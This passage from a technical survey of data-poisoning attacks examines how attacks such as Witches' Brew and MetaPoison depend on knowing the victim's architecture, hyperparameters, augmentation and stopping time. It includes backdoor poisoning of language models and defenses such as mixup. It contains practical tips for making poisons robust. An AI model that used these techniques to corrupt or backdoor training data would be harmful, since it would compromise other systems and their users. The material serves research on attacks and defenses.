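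The formula contains no learning rate, batch size or number of steps, and it depends on the clean training data only through the trained network. But the architecture affects every gradient in the formula. Whether it is better to ignore the gradients' lengths also depends on the network. Matching lengths as well as directions cut the success rate on ResNet-18 from 91.25% to 61.25%, but it worked better than matching directions alone on very narrow versions of the same network.

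Geiping and colleagues also prove a proposition about when such an attack should work. Suppose that $L_{\text{adv}}$ has a lower bound and that its gradient changes by at most $C$ times the distance moved. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between the gradients of the adversarial loss and the training loss at step $k$. If the victim uses gradient descent and the learning rate $a_k$ satisfies

$$a_k C < \beta \cos\gamma_k\, \frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_k)\|}$$

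for some fixed $\beta < 1$, then that step lowers the adversarial loss. (The proposition as printed has the ratio upside down; this is the form that its proof supports.) If the cosine also stays above some positive number from a certain step onward, the gradient of the adversarial loss tends to zero. This second part also requires that the learning rate not shrink too fast, which the proposition doesn't mention.

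The victim's learning rate matters to the guarantee even though the attacker never uses it. If the steps are too large, the victim can overshoot and end up with a higher adversarial loss. A zero gradient means only that training has stopped improving $L_{\text{adv}}$ locally, not that the model gives the target the attacker's label.

The attack aligns the poisons' gradient with the adversarial gradient at one set of weights, but the proposition requires the whole training gradient to be aligned at nearly every step, and with a 1% budget, 99% of the data is clean. This is the largest gap between the proposition and what the attack controls. Geiping and colleagues checked the alignment on a ResNet-18. When they trained on clean data, the average alignment with the attacker's goal was negative for most of the run, so ordinary training worked against the attack. When they included the poisons,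 the average stayed positive throughout. This is good evidence for the mechanism when the victim's architecture matches the surrogate's, but it doesn't establish the mechanism for other architectures.

The four methods need the following:

| Method | Training steps it follows | Uses a learning rate | Weights it needs | Training data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient | a shortened run, 60 to 200 steps | yes | every step of the run | full set or a substitute |
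| Metagradients | the whole run | yes | every step of the run | full set |
| MetaPoison | 2 at a time | yes | 24 partly trained surrogates | full set |
| Witches' Brew | none | no | one trained network | the images to alter |

### When the victim changes the settings

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how different attackers could work together, assumes that someone who only supplies data can neither see nor change the model's hyperparameters. Under that assumption, an attack that needs the right learning rate poses little threat.

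In 2020, Huang and colleagues tested whether poisons still work when the victim's training settings differ from the attacker's. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all of dogs, to make the victim classify a particular bird as a dog. They made the poisons on a six-layer network with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no regularization (measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights), then changed these settings one at a time for the victims. For each setting and each of ten target birds, they trained 30 victims. Large changes to the learning rate or batch size reduced the success rate only modestly.

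This is the most direct evidence on hyperparameters among these studies, and 300 victims per setting is a large sample. But it covers only one pair of classes and one architecture, and the attack's crafting method averages over many stages of training. A method that closely follows a single training run might be more sensitive to hyperparameters.

Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet experiments offer less direct evidence. They used pretrained networks from a public library as surrogates and trained the victims on their own 40-epoch schedule, without trying to match the surrogates' training. The attack still succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18 victims with only 0.05% of the images poisoned.

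An attacker could benefit from knowing how much noise the victim's optimizer adds. Differentially private training limits the influence of any one example by clipping gradients and adding random noise to them. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, enough noise to push the attack's success rate below 15% also lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 20 points. An attacker who knew the amount of noise could recover some of the lost success by applying similar clipping and noise to the gradients while crafting the poison.

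### When the victim changes the architecture

Huang and colleagues also made poisons on each of three networks and tested them on the others: the six-layer network, VGG13 (an older and plainer design) and ResNet20 (a network with shortcut connections between layers). Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other architectures, about as often as on ResNet20 itself. Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because their VGG13 has no batch normalization, and batch normalization may keep the crafting from overfitting to the surrogate. If so, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can partly compensate by choosing a good surrogate.

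Witches' Brew was more sensitive to the architecture. Geiping and colleagues tested it on 100 random combinations of target and poison images, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 and changing each color value by at most 8 out of 255. They trained every victim model from scratch.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
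| two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one raised success against ResNet-18 victims but not against VGG11 victims. Adding VGG11 surrogates raised success on VGG11 from 7% to 35% and lowered it on ResNet-18 by six points, which is within the margin of error for 100 trials. The attacker therefore didn't need to know which of the three architectures the victim would use, only that it would be one of them. The experiment didn't include a victim outside the mixed set, so it doesn't show how well mixing surrogates works when the attacker's list is incomplete.

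The 2020 benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reports the same 45% and 8% for the single surrogate, but 25% instead of 36% on MobileNetV2. Because two reports of the same test differ this much, the ranking of ResNet-18 above MobileNetV2 is more reliable than the size of the gap.

The figures of 8% for one attack and more than 70% for the other are also hard to reconcile, since both attacks moved poisons from a ResNet to a VGG network. Huang and colleagues allowed the attacker to shift the images' colors as well as individual pixels, trained the victims without augmentation, and used a single pair of classes. The benchmark conditions were stricter on all these points. How much a wrong guess about the architecture weakens an attack evidently depends on how strong the attack is in other respects, so no single figure will hold across studies.

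Architecture can also be difficult to separate from the other settings. In Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the ResNets had an initial learning rate of 0.1 and the other networks had one of 0.01. A victim with a different architecture could therefore have a learning rate ten times higher or lower.

### Harder victims and less-informed attackers

An attack can fail under a new training recipe because the attacker guessed wrong, or because the new victim is harder to poison even for an attacker who knows everything about it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* lets us distinguish these explanations in a few cases.

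The benchmark first reproduced four attacks from 2018 and 2019 under roughly their original conditions, with success rates between 69% and 92%, and then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision and convex polytope are targeted attacks that alter poisons so that their internal representations in the network lie close to the target's or surround it. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses a similar idea, with a patch as the trigger. All three assume that the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network. The fourth attack, a clean-label backdoor, targets victims who train from scratch.

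The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 69% of the time on AlexNet, a 2012 network design. On ResNet-18, it succeeded 18% of the time when the attacker apparently could craft the poisons on that network, and 2% when the attacker had crafted them on AlexNet. Most of the drop therefore came from ResNet-18 being harder to poison. For feature collision, the rate fell from 92% to 4% on ResNet-18 whether or not the attacker knew the architecture, so not knowing it made no measurable difference. Convex polytope, by contrast, reached 88% on a known ResNet-18 but only 16% on a MobileNetV2 that the attacker had not used for crafting.

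The benchmark concludes that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. But most of its comparisons also changed how the images were processed, by adding augmentation and rescaling the pixel values. With Adam throughout, these changes alone lowered the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 42% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 37%. Switching to SGD then raised feature collision to 51% and lowered convex polytope to 12% (the main text gives 19.09%). With 100 trials each, the rise could be due to chance, but the fall is too large for that. The switch also changed the learning rate and schedule, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

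The four older attacks failed most consistently when the victim trained from scratch, starting from random weights. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, none succeeded more than 4% of the time on any of three common networks. The clean-label backdoor was designed for training from scratch, but its success had already fallen from 86% to 10% when the benchmark halved the permitted change to each pixel. The other three attacks depend on a fixed internal representation, which a network doesn't provide when it learns its own from the poisoned data. Geiping and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put the older objectives into their own crafting procedure. On ResNet-18, matching gradients succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. Feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time on a shallower six-layer network with larger changes allowed.

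The benchmark also tested a later method from the same family, Bullseye Polytope, on victims who kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only its last layer. The attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's own pretrained network, and 8.5% when the victim used one of two other architectures. On a second dataset, the rates were 100% and 10.5%. These tests changed the weights along with the architecture, so they don't show how well the attack works when the attacker has the right architecture but different pretrained weights.

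As with Witches' Brew, crafting the poisons on several architectures helped. With 250 poisons among 2,500 fine-tuning images, a much larger share than in the other tests, it raised feature collision's success rate from 17% to 69% on networks the attacker had no access to, but lowered it from 93% to 79% on the known network.

### Google's hidden recipe

Changing one setting at a time doesn't show what happens when the attacker is wrong about several at once. The tests on Google's Cloud AutoML, described in the previous section, come closer to showing this.

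Huang and colleagues' success rate there was more than 15% at a 0.5% budget, using poisons made on ResNet20. When the victim was also a ResNet20, the same kind of attack succeeded 72% of the time at a 1% budget. Because the budgets differ, not knowing the victim's training setup can't explain the whole gap.

Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and their attack on AutoML fully succeeded in one of five runs. All five runs used the same target and poisons, so they measure variation in AutoML's training, not how well the attack would work on other images. The attacker also had to make more visible changes than in the other experiments, up to 32 out of 255 per color value. When the architecture was known, a limit of 8 and half as many poisons had been enough for 80% success.

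Both results show that an attack can succeed even when the attacker never saw the victim's training recipe. They also suggest that success becomes much less likely, though neither experiment shows which hidden setting was responsible. Google's service as it was in 2020 is also a dated example of a victim.

### Transfer tests since 2025

Newer tests have found better transfer, but mostly for attacks that depend less on the surrogate or give the attacker more control over the data. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) studies backdoors that send triggered images to several target classes instead of one. The attack uses a surrogate, and the experiments varied the surrogate's architecture (ResNet18, VGG16 or MobileNetV2) and optimizer (Adam or SGD) while keeping the victim the same. Results stayed within 3.28% of those from a matched surrogate, and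 within 1% in 18 of 25 configurations.

This design isolates the effect of the attacker's ignorance, because the victim never gets any harder to poison, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work on a different victim. The result also doesn't contradict the 8% for Witches' Brew on VGG11, because it is easier for a surrogate to help choose target classes than to supply the right gradient for every pixel.

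*Osmosis Distillation* (2026) varied the victim instead. The attack hides a second task in a dataset that victims download and use for fine-tuning. The poisons came from a ResNet-18's training runs, and the victims were three other networks, including the more recent ConvNeXt. The hidden task had a 97.90% success rate on one of them, DenseNet-121. The architecture probably mattered so little partly because an attacker who supplies the dataset has far more influence than one who alters 1% of it.

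*Pick Your Poison* (2026) examined how the choice of examples for a poison set affects the strength of a backdoor in a language model. It chose sets using only LLaMA-3-8B and tested them on nine other models. Many of the chosen sets did better than random ones when the backdoor was meant to make the model refuse or comply with requests, but results for a third goal, labeled "command", were more mixed. The best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random sets for all three goals. The advantage could be small. In one case, the best chosen set's average loss on triggered inputs was about 7% below the random average. An attacker who guesses the model wrong here loses some of the benefit of careful selection, and the backdoor may still work with a random set.

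### Which details matter most

An attacker benefits most from knowing whether the victim will start from pretrained weights and, if so, which ones. Huang and colleagues needed about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 for 100% success when the victim fine-tuned a network that the attacker also had. Against victims trained from scratch, they used 500 and succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time. Attacks that rely on a fixed internal representation usually fail when the attacker's assumption about fine-tuning is wrong.

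Architecture is the next most important thing for the attacker to know, at least for clean-label attacks on image classifiers. The attacker needs surrogates that resemble the victim's network, but they don't have to match it exactly. Several different surrogates protect against a wrong guess better than several copies of one. Details within an architecture can matter too, as the 30% loss of effect in Engstrom and colleagues' test shows.

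The learning rate and batch size seem to matter least. MetaPoison lost little effectiveness when they changed, and Witches' Brew never uses them. The evidence on the optimizer is weaker, because the benchmark's results differ in direction from one attack to another. None of these studies measures how Witches' Brew or the metagradient attack responds when only the victim's learning rate changes.

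## Knowledge of the data augmentation

Data augmentation alters the poisoned images before they reach the victim's network, so the attacker can't know exactly which images the network will train on. Misjudging the learning rate doesn't create this uncertainty. In Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the victim's software adds a blank border four pixels wide to each 32-by-32 image, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square, and flips the result left to right half the time. This gives 81 positions and 162 possible versions, and the software picks one at random each time it uses the image. Over 40 epochs, a poison has about a 22% chance of reaching the network unaltered at least once.

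Augmentation weakens some changes to an image much more than others. Suppose an attacker makes the columns of pixels alternately brighter and darker. A sideways shift of one pixel reverses this pattern. Leaving flips aside, five of the nine possible sideways shifts preserve the pattern and four reverse it, so in a model that just adds up weighted pixels, eight ninths of the effect cancels on average. A change that varied smoothly over ten pixels would lose much less. Real image networks are less sensitive to shifts than this model, but an attacker who ignores augmentation has no reason to avoid patterns that shifts largely cancel.

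### The family and the draws

The attacker might not know the family of transformations, which covers whether the victim crops, flips or blends images, and how strongly and how often. Or the attacker might know the family but not the draws, which are the particular crops or flips that the software picks for each image at each step. In the notation $A(D, P;\, h, T, r)$, the family is part of the recipe $h$ and the draws are part of the random choices $r$.

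An attacker can cope with unknown draws by averaging over them. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the poison images, $Q$ the family together with the probability of each transformation, and $\tau_i$ the transformation drawn for image $i$. For an attack that matches gradients, such as Witches' Brew, the objective becomes

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n \sim Q}\Big[\,B\big(\tau_1(x_1),\dots,\tau_n(x_n);\,\theta\big)\Big],$$

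where $B$ is the mismatch between the poisons' gradient and the gradient the attacker wants, at the surrogate's weights $\theta$. The draws appear only inside the average. The attacker needs $Q$, but can use any draws from it in place of the victim's.

Geiping and colleagues estimate this average one draw at a time by applying random shifts, crops and flips during crafting. At each of 250 steps, their code draws a new transformation for every poison, computes $B$ from the transformed images, and works backwards through the transformation to find how the original pixels should change. The transformation has a usable derivative because each pixel of the transformed image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original.

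The victim's training also averages over augmentations to some extent. With 500 poisons and 40 epochs, it draws 20,000 random augmentations of the poisons. Even an attacker who knew all of them in advance would probably gain little, because each poison is a single image that has to work under about 40 different crops and flips.

### The cost of ignoring augmentation

Geiping and colleagues tested how much this averaging helps. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, changed each color value by at most 16 out of 255, and attacked ResNet-18 networks. Each success rate below comes from ten random combinations of target and poison images, with eight newly trained victims for each.

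| Surrogates | Attacker averages over augmentations | Victim augments | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% | 12.27 |
| 8 | no | no, as printed | 78.75% | 11.77 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% | 6.14 |

Against victims that augmented their data, averaging raised the single-surrogate attack's success from 32.5% to 91.25%. The victims trained the same way in both cases, so the gain of almost 59 points comes from the attacker's use of the augmentation family, and it is too large to be chance. Success was still below the 100% reached against victims that didn't augment. That gap combines the effect of not knowing the draws with any tendency of augmentation to make networks harder to poison, and with only ten combinations it could also be noise. Not knowing the draws therefore seems to have reduced the attack's success very little.

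The table in Geiping and colleagues' paper probably contains a misprint where it marks the victim in the eight-surrogate result as not augmenting. One surrogate already succeeded every time against such victims, so the extra seven would have made the attack worse. The caption also presents averaging over augmentations as a replacement for an eight-model ensemble that takes less computation, which makes sense only if the ensemble was also tested against a victim that augmented. If the mark is a misprint, using more surrogates raised success from 32.5% to 78.75% without any knowledge of the augmentation.

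Huang and colleagues made their MetaPoison images without augmentation, then trained victims with standard random crops and flips. They report "some, but not substantial degradation in success" and call this robustness surprising. Using 24 surrogate networks may have kept the poisons from depending on fine details of any one network, and the attack's color shifts survive cropping and flipping. However, when Geiping and colleagues tested MetaPoison in their own setup, which used random pairs of classes and victims that normally augment, it succeeded 42.5% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 90% for Witches' Brew.

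Augmentation can also weaken an attack without distorting the poisons. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 11% when the victim's network was pretrained with crops and flips. Apparently nothing else about the setup changed, and the attacker still had the pretrained network. If so, the better-trained network was harder to poison, and knowing more about the augmentation wouldn't have restored the attack's success rate.

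Victims have a strong reason to use the standard family of augmentations. In the same benchmark, adding crops and flips raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.10% to 94.96%. An attacker who assumes that the victim doesn't augment is therefore probably wrong, and a test that switches augmentation off for both sides makes that assumption true by design.

### When the victim mixes images

An attacker who prepares for crops and flips may still face a victim who uses something else. In mixup, the victim trains on blends of two images and their labels:

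$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

with a new random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each time. When 1% of the data is poisoned, a poison's partner is almost always a clean image. On average the blend halves the attacker's changes to the pixels, and a four-way blend quarters them. CutMix instead pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle. MaxUp makes several augmented versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

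*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested these augmentations as defenses against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, again with a 1% budget and a bound of 16. The basic attacker didn't know about the defense, while the adaptive attacker knew about it and trained the surrogate with the same augmentation as the victim.

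| Victim's augmentation | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

Testing a defense only against an uninformed attacker can be misleading. Four-way mixup stops almost every attack when the attacker doesn't know the victim uses it, but an attacker who does know succeeds more than half the time. Two-way mixup and cutout also lose much of their benefit against an informed attacker. MaxUp remains the most effective, but it lowers the victim's accuracy by six points, and four-way mixup lowers it by almost five. The paper's title is therefore accurate only for the milder defenses, against which an informed attacker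 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

These percentages are rough. Borgnia and colleagues describe them as averages over 20 runs, so each run would count for five percentage points, but some of the printed figures aren't multiples of five. The adaptive attack's lower success rate against CutMix, 60% instead of 75%, could easily be due to chance.

Borgnia and colleagues suggest another explanation: a mixup blend still contains the whole altered image, while an attacker who faces CutMix can't know where the cut will fall. The victim's random draws would then matter. But an attacker doesn't know the victim's crops either, and can compensate by averaging over possible crops. As Borgnia and colleagues describe it, the adaptive attack used the augmentation only to train the surrogate and did not average over possible cuts while crafting the poisons. An attacker who did both might do better, so these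 results probably understate how much it helps to know the augmentation family.

The protection also depends on the kind of attack. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of this work, tested a backdoor that uses a small patch as its trigger. The attacker, who made no attempt to adapt to the augmentation, put the patch on every training image of one class. The trained network then assigned 98.3% of patched images from another class to that class. With mixup the rate was 99.8%, because the patch still appeared in every blend that contained the class. CutMix reduced the rate to 14.1%, because a pasted rectangle often shows part of an object without the patch, so the network has to learn what the class looks like. CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85.0% to 94.2%.

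Data augmentation also weakened some older targeted attacks more than others. Mixup and CutMix each reduced the success rate of feature collision from 80% to 5%, but convex polytope still succeeded 70% of the time against mixup and 50% against CutMix. On ImageNet, the success rate of Witches' Brew fell from 90% to 50% with two-way mixup and to 30% with four-way mixup, in ten trials each.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites the 2021 paper in recommending mixup and CutMix for diluting backdoor triggers. However, mixup failed in that paper when the whole class carried the trigger. Another survey, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), is more cautious. It describes the effect of augmentation on poisoning attacks as unpredictable and calls for more research.

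Borgnia and colleagues (2021) also offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on hiding the family. The victim blends $k$ images at a time and adds random noise to the result. This limits how much a few poisons can change the probability of any outcome, and the limit is provably at least $k$ times stronger than with the same noise on unmixed images. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows $k$ and the amount of noise. But the probability is over the random draws, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who sees them before choosing the poisons.

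### Data that someone wants to make useless

A wrong guess about the augmentation family also weakens availability poisoning. *ARMOR* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers people who add faint noise to their photos before posting them, so that nobody can train a good model on them. The paper calls these people defenders, but in this report's terms they are the poisoners, and whoever trains on the photos is the victim. One existing method chooses noise that makes the training loss very small, so the network learns little from the real content of the images.

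On CIFAR-10, this noise cut a large network's accuracy from 95.52% to 21.38%. When the victim used DeepAA, which searches for a good combination of augmentations, the noise cut accuracy only from 96.54% to 66.14%, a drop about 40% as large.

ARMOR, a method from Gong and colleagues, is designed for a poisoner who knows neither the victim's architecture nor its augmentation. For each class of images, it searches for a stand-in augmentation that keeps the transformed images statistically close to the originals, then optimizes the noise with that augmentation applied. In tests with five augmentation methods, it lowered accuracy by up to 60% more than earlier kinds of noise. Although that is the best case, it suggests that a well-chosen stand-in can partly make up for not knowing which family of augmentations the victim uses.

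Even a poisoner who knows that the victim augments needs some idea of when training will stop, because preparing for augmentation isn't always the better choice. In *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022) trained a network to produce availability poisons, with and without random augmentation in its objective, and tested them on ResNet-18 victims. Without augmentation in the objective, the victim's accuracy peaked at 61% after four epochs and fell to 10% by epoch 60. With it, accuracy peaked at 39% but was still 36% at the end. Poisons that combined both kinds of perturbation gave a peak of 41% and a final accuracy of 6%.

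### From crops to paraphrase

For text, the closest equivalents of crops and flips are paraphrase and changes of format, such as turning a paragraph into a list. An attacker may still know the family of augmentations without knowing the random draws. For example, they may know that the victim paraphrases the data, and with which model, but not the exact wording it will produce. But the percentages from CIFAR-10 don't apply to text.

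A crop keeps most of an image's pixels, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a text. Paraphrasing could therefore remove a poison that depends on an exact phrase but barely affect one that depends on meaning or tone. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poison that survived even when another model paraphrased every training sample.

Paraphrasing also changes the attacker's calculation. A small change to a pixel causes a small, computable change in the cropped image. Words are discrete, so the attacker can't calculate in the same way how a small edit would change the paraphrase, and would have to generate many paraphrases and keep the poison texts that do well across them. The victim may also paraphrase the dataset only once, before training, instead of making a new version for every epoch. Each poison text then has one random paraphrase, so the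 attacker has to rely on many poisons, rather than many epochs, to average out the randomness.

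## Knowledge of when training stops

Longer training exposes the network to each poison more times. In the one-number model from the first section, a poison that failed at step 15 succeeded at step 16. Attackers rarely know the stopping time that precisely, and what they have to guess depends on the victim's stopping rule.

### Four ways to stop

Many victims train for a fixed number of epochs or, with a language model, a fixed number of tokens (word fragments). The attacker then needs to predict only that number, but other settings depend on it. Victims often lower the learning rate as the planned end approaches, so a 40-epoch run produces a different model from the one a 200-epoch run has at epoch 40.

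Other victims use a patience rule, which ends training once validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs. To predict when training will stop, the attacker needs to know that number and the small fluctuations in accuracy between epochs, since a chance improvement in one epoch can prolong the run.

A victim can also train for all $T$ epochs and then keep the best saved model, which comes from epoch

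$$t^\star = \arg\max_{t \le T} v_t.$$

If the peak comes well before the end of training, the attacker doesn't need to know $T$. But the attack has to be working at $t^\star$, and nothing that happens afterwards helps it.

Finally, training may stop when the compute budget runs out. In their test of Google's Cloud AutoML, Huang and colleagues set this budget at one node-hour. To convert that into training steps, an attacker would need to know the hardware's speed, the network's size and the batch size, all of which the service hides. Their attack still succeeded in some attempts, so it can't have depended on knowing the number of steps.

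A victim can combine these rules, for example by training until the money runs out and then keeping the best model. The developer of a language model may also continue training on clean data after the last poisoned step.

Poisons in the validation set can bias validation accuracy in favor of backdoored models. A victim who sets aside a random tenth of a scraped dataset for validation will set aside roughly a tenth of the poisons too. Suppose 0.5% of the validation examples are mislabeled poisons. A model that has learned the backdoor gives these examples the attacker's labels, so it can score up to half a percentage point higher than an otherwise equal model that hasn't. Late in training, when accuracy barely changes between epochs, that difference could easily determine which model the victim keeps. Clean-label poisons have much less of this effect because a normal model classifies most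 of them correctly anyway. A hand-checked validation set avoids the bias, but it won't expose a backdoor unless some of its inputs contain the trigger.

### Poisons that take effect late

Networks often learn the ordinary task before they learn from a few unusual examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured this delay in a three-billion-parameter language model during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on written instructions paired with good answers. They used about 5,000 examples from ten datasets and added 100 mislabeled poisons containing a chosen phrase, to make the model judge any text with that phrase as positive.

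The model labeled 21.4% of negative texts containing the phrase as positive after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. These texts came from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. The largest changes came after three to six epochs. Ordinary validation accuracy rose much faster and at two epochs was only 4.5% lower than at ten.

A test of a filtering defense gives separate evidence of the delay. Wan and colleagues ranked the training examples by their loss, expecting the poisons to have high losses because their labels were wrong. After two epochs of training, discarding the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss removed half of the poisons. After six epochs, they would have had to discard 53.2%, which is no better than discarding at random. By then the model fitted the poisons about as well as the rest of the data.

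Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, had seen a similar delay in a sentiment classifier. The attack's success rate climbed gradually, while validation accuracy rose quickly and then mostly leveled off. They stopped training each victim when validation accuracy peaked, which was late enough for the attack to work. For each of three phrases, the victim misclassified every test input when 50 examples in a dataset of 67,439 were poisons containing the phrase. Validation accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points, so the victim had no reason to stop sooner.

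"Early stopping" usually means stopping training at the validation peak, or keeping the model from that point, to avoid overfitting. Wallace and colleagues' defense instead stops training before the peak, accepting some loss of accuracy. Stopping at the peak did not protect the victim models in their experiments. It also would not have ended training after two epochs for Wan and colleagues' victim, because validation accuracy was higher after ten epochs than after two.

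Clean-label attacks on image classifiers also benefit from longer training. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained undefended ResNet-18 models on 100 CIFAR-10 datasets that Geiping and colleagues had poisoned with Witches' Brew. The attack altered 1% of the images, changing each color value in them by at most 8 out of 255.

| Victim's training | Attack succeeds | Victim's accuracy |
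|---|---|---|
| 40 epochs | 25% | 92.48% |
| 200 epochs | 45% | 94.95% |

The poisoned datasets were the same in both rows, and the difference of 20 points is too large to be chance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the stopping time, because the 40-epoch victims lowered their learning rate at epochs 25 and 35, and the 200-epoch victims at epochs 100 and 150. A victim who planned for 200 epochs and stopped at 40 would still have had the high initial learning rate, and the attack's success rate might have been higher or lower than 25%.

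The strength of the poisons mattered more than the length of training. When the attacker could change each color value by 16 instead of 8, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials after only 40 epochs.

### When the victim keeps the best model

Availability poisons can also act late, but the damage is visible in validation accuracy, so a victim who keeps the best saved model can avoid much of it without suspecting an attack. For example, models trained on the poisons that van Vlijmen and colleagues made without augmentation were far more accurate after a few epochs than at the end of training.

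Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, compared 25 availability poisons. For each one, they poisoned all of CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-18 on it for 100 epochs, and recorded the network's highest and final accuracy on clean test images. Some of the poisons were error-maximizing, which means they alter images so that an already trained network misclassifies them. Others were error-minimizing, with noise that makes the training loss very small. The rest used a random pattern for each class.

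| Poison | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| error-maximizing, 250 crafting steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| error-maximizing, 100 crafting steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| random pattern, very fine | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| random pattern, four large patches | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| error-minimizing, separate noise for each image | 33.77% | 32.83% |

Of the 25 poisons, the error-maximizing poison with 250 crafting steps gave the victim's network the lowest final accuracy. But that network had reached 57.30% at epoch 8, seven times its final accuracy. Eight of the poisons brought final accuracy below 15%, yet peak accuracy under those eight ranged from about 25% to 70%. Final accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a poison works against a victim who keeps the best model from training.

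Keeping the best model only partly protects the victim. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 57% accuracy is still poor, and against the four-patch pattern the victim's accuracy never rose above 25%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured how fast the network learned each poisoned dataset, using the first epoch at which its training loss fell below 0.5. The sooner this happened, the lower the peak accuracy tended to be. They show the relationship in a plot, without a correlation coefficient, and describe the threshold as arbitrary. A plausible explanation is that a network that can quickly predict the labels from the added pattern reaches a small training loss before it has learned much about the objects in the images. If the pattern is harder to learn, the network may learn useful features first, and the victim can save a model from that period.

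Crafting the poisons for more steps didn't reliably make them act sooner. The victim's accuracy peaked lower with the error-maximizing poison crafted for 100 steps than with the one crafted for 250, even though the images from the 250-step procedure fooled other networks more often. An attacker who expects the victim to keep the best model should therefore track accuracy throughout a trial run and try to lower its peak.

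The escape also requires some clean validation data. These attackers altered every training image, so a victim who took the validation set from the same source would probably measure accuracy on poisoned images. A network that relies on the added patterns can do very well on such images, especially if every image of a class carries the same pattern. The victim might then keep the model that does worst on clean images.

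### Poisons for every stage of training

An attacker who doesn't know when training will stop can make poisons that push the weights in a useful direction at many different stages. MetaPoison does this by staggering its 24 surrogates. Before crafting begins, the attacker trains the first for one epoch, the second for two, and so on. The attacker then adjusts the poisons to reduce

$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{j=1}^{24} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^{(j)}_{+2}\big),$$

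where $\theta^{(j)}_{+2}$ stands for the weights of surrogate $j$ after two more steps on data that includes the poisons. Between adjustments, every surrogate trains for another epoch, and those that reach the end of the range start again.

Success rose with the number of surrogates until it leveled off at around 24. Wallace and colleagues similarly protected their attack on text classifiers by averaging over clean models trained with different seeds and stopped at different epochs.

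This method averages over the stages of training at which a network might encounter a poison, but it doesn't directly require the attack to succeed by any particular epoch. A poison could move the network slightly toward the attacker's goal at every stage and still need 50 epochs to change the target's predicted label.

Huang and colleagues show how the poison's effect accumulates over a training run. They chose one bird image as the target and trained 72 ResNet20 victims with different seeds at each of three poison levels: 0%, 0.5% and 5% of the training data. Throughout the 200 epochs, they recorded the adversarial loss, which is below zero when the network gives the bird the attacker's label.

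The loss started at about the same value in all three groups. Without poisons, it rose to around 12 and leveled off. With 5% poisons, it fell to around −6, and nearly every attack succeeded. With 0.5%, it hovered around zero for the rest of training. The loss also varied a lot between victims and from step to step within a single run.

With a 5% budget, an attacker hardly needs to know when the victim will stop training, as long as it isn't near the very beginning. With a 0.5% budget, the same victim could give the attacker's label at one epoch and the correct label soon afterwards, so even a good estimate of the stopping time might not be precise enough. A larger budget can make up for not knowing when training will end, as the stronger poison did in the one-number model.

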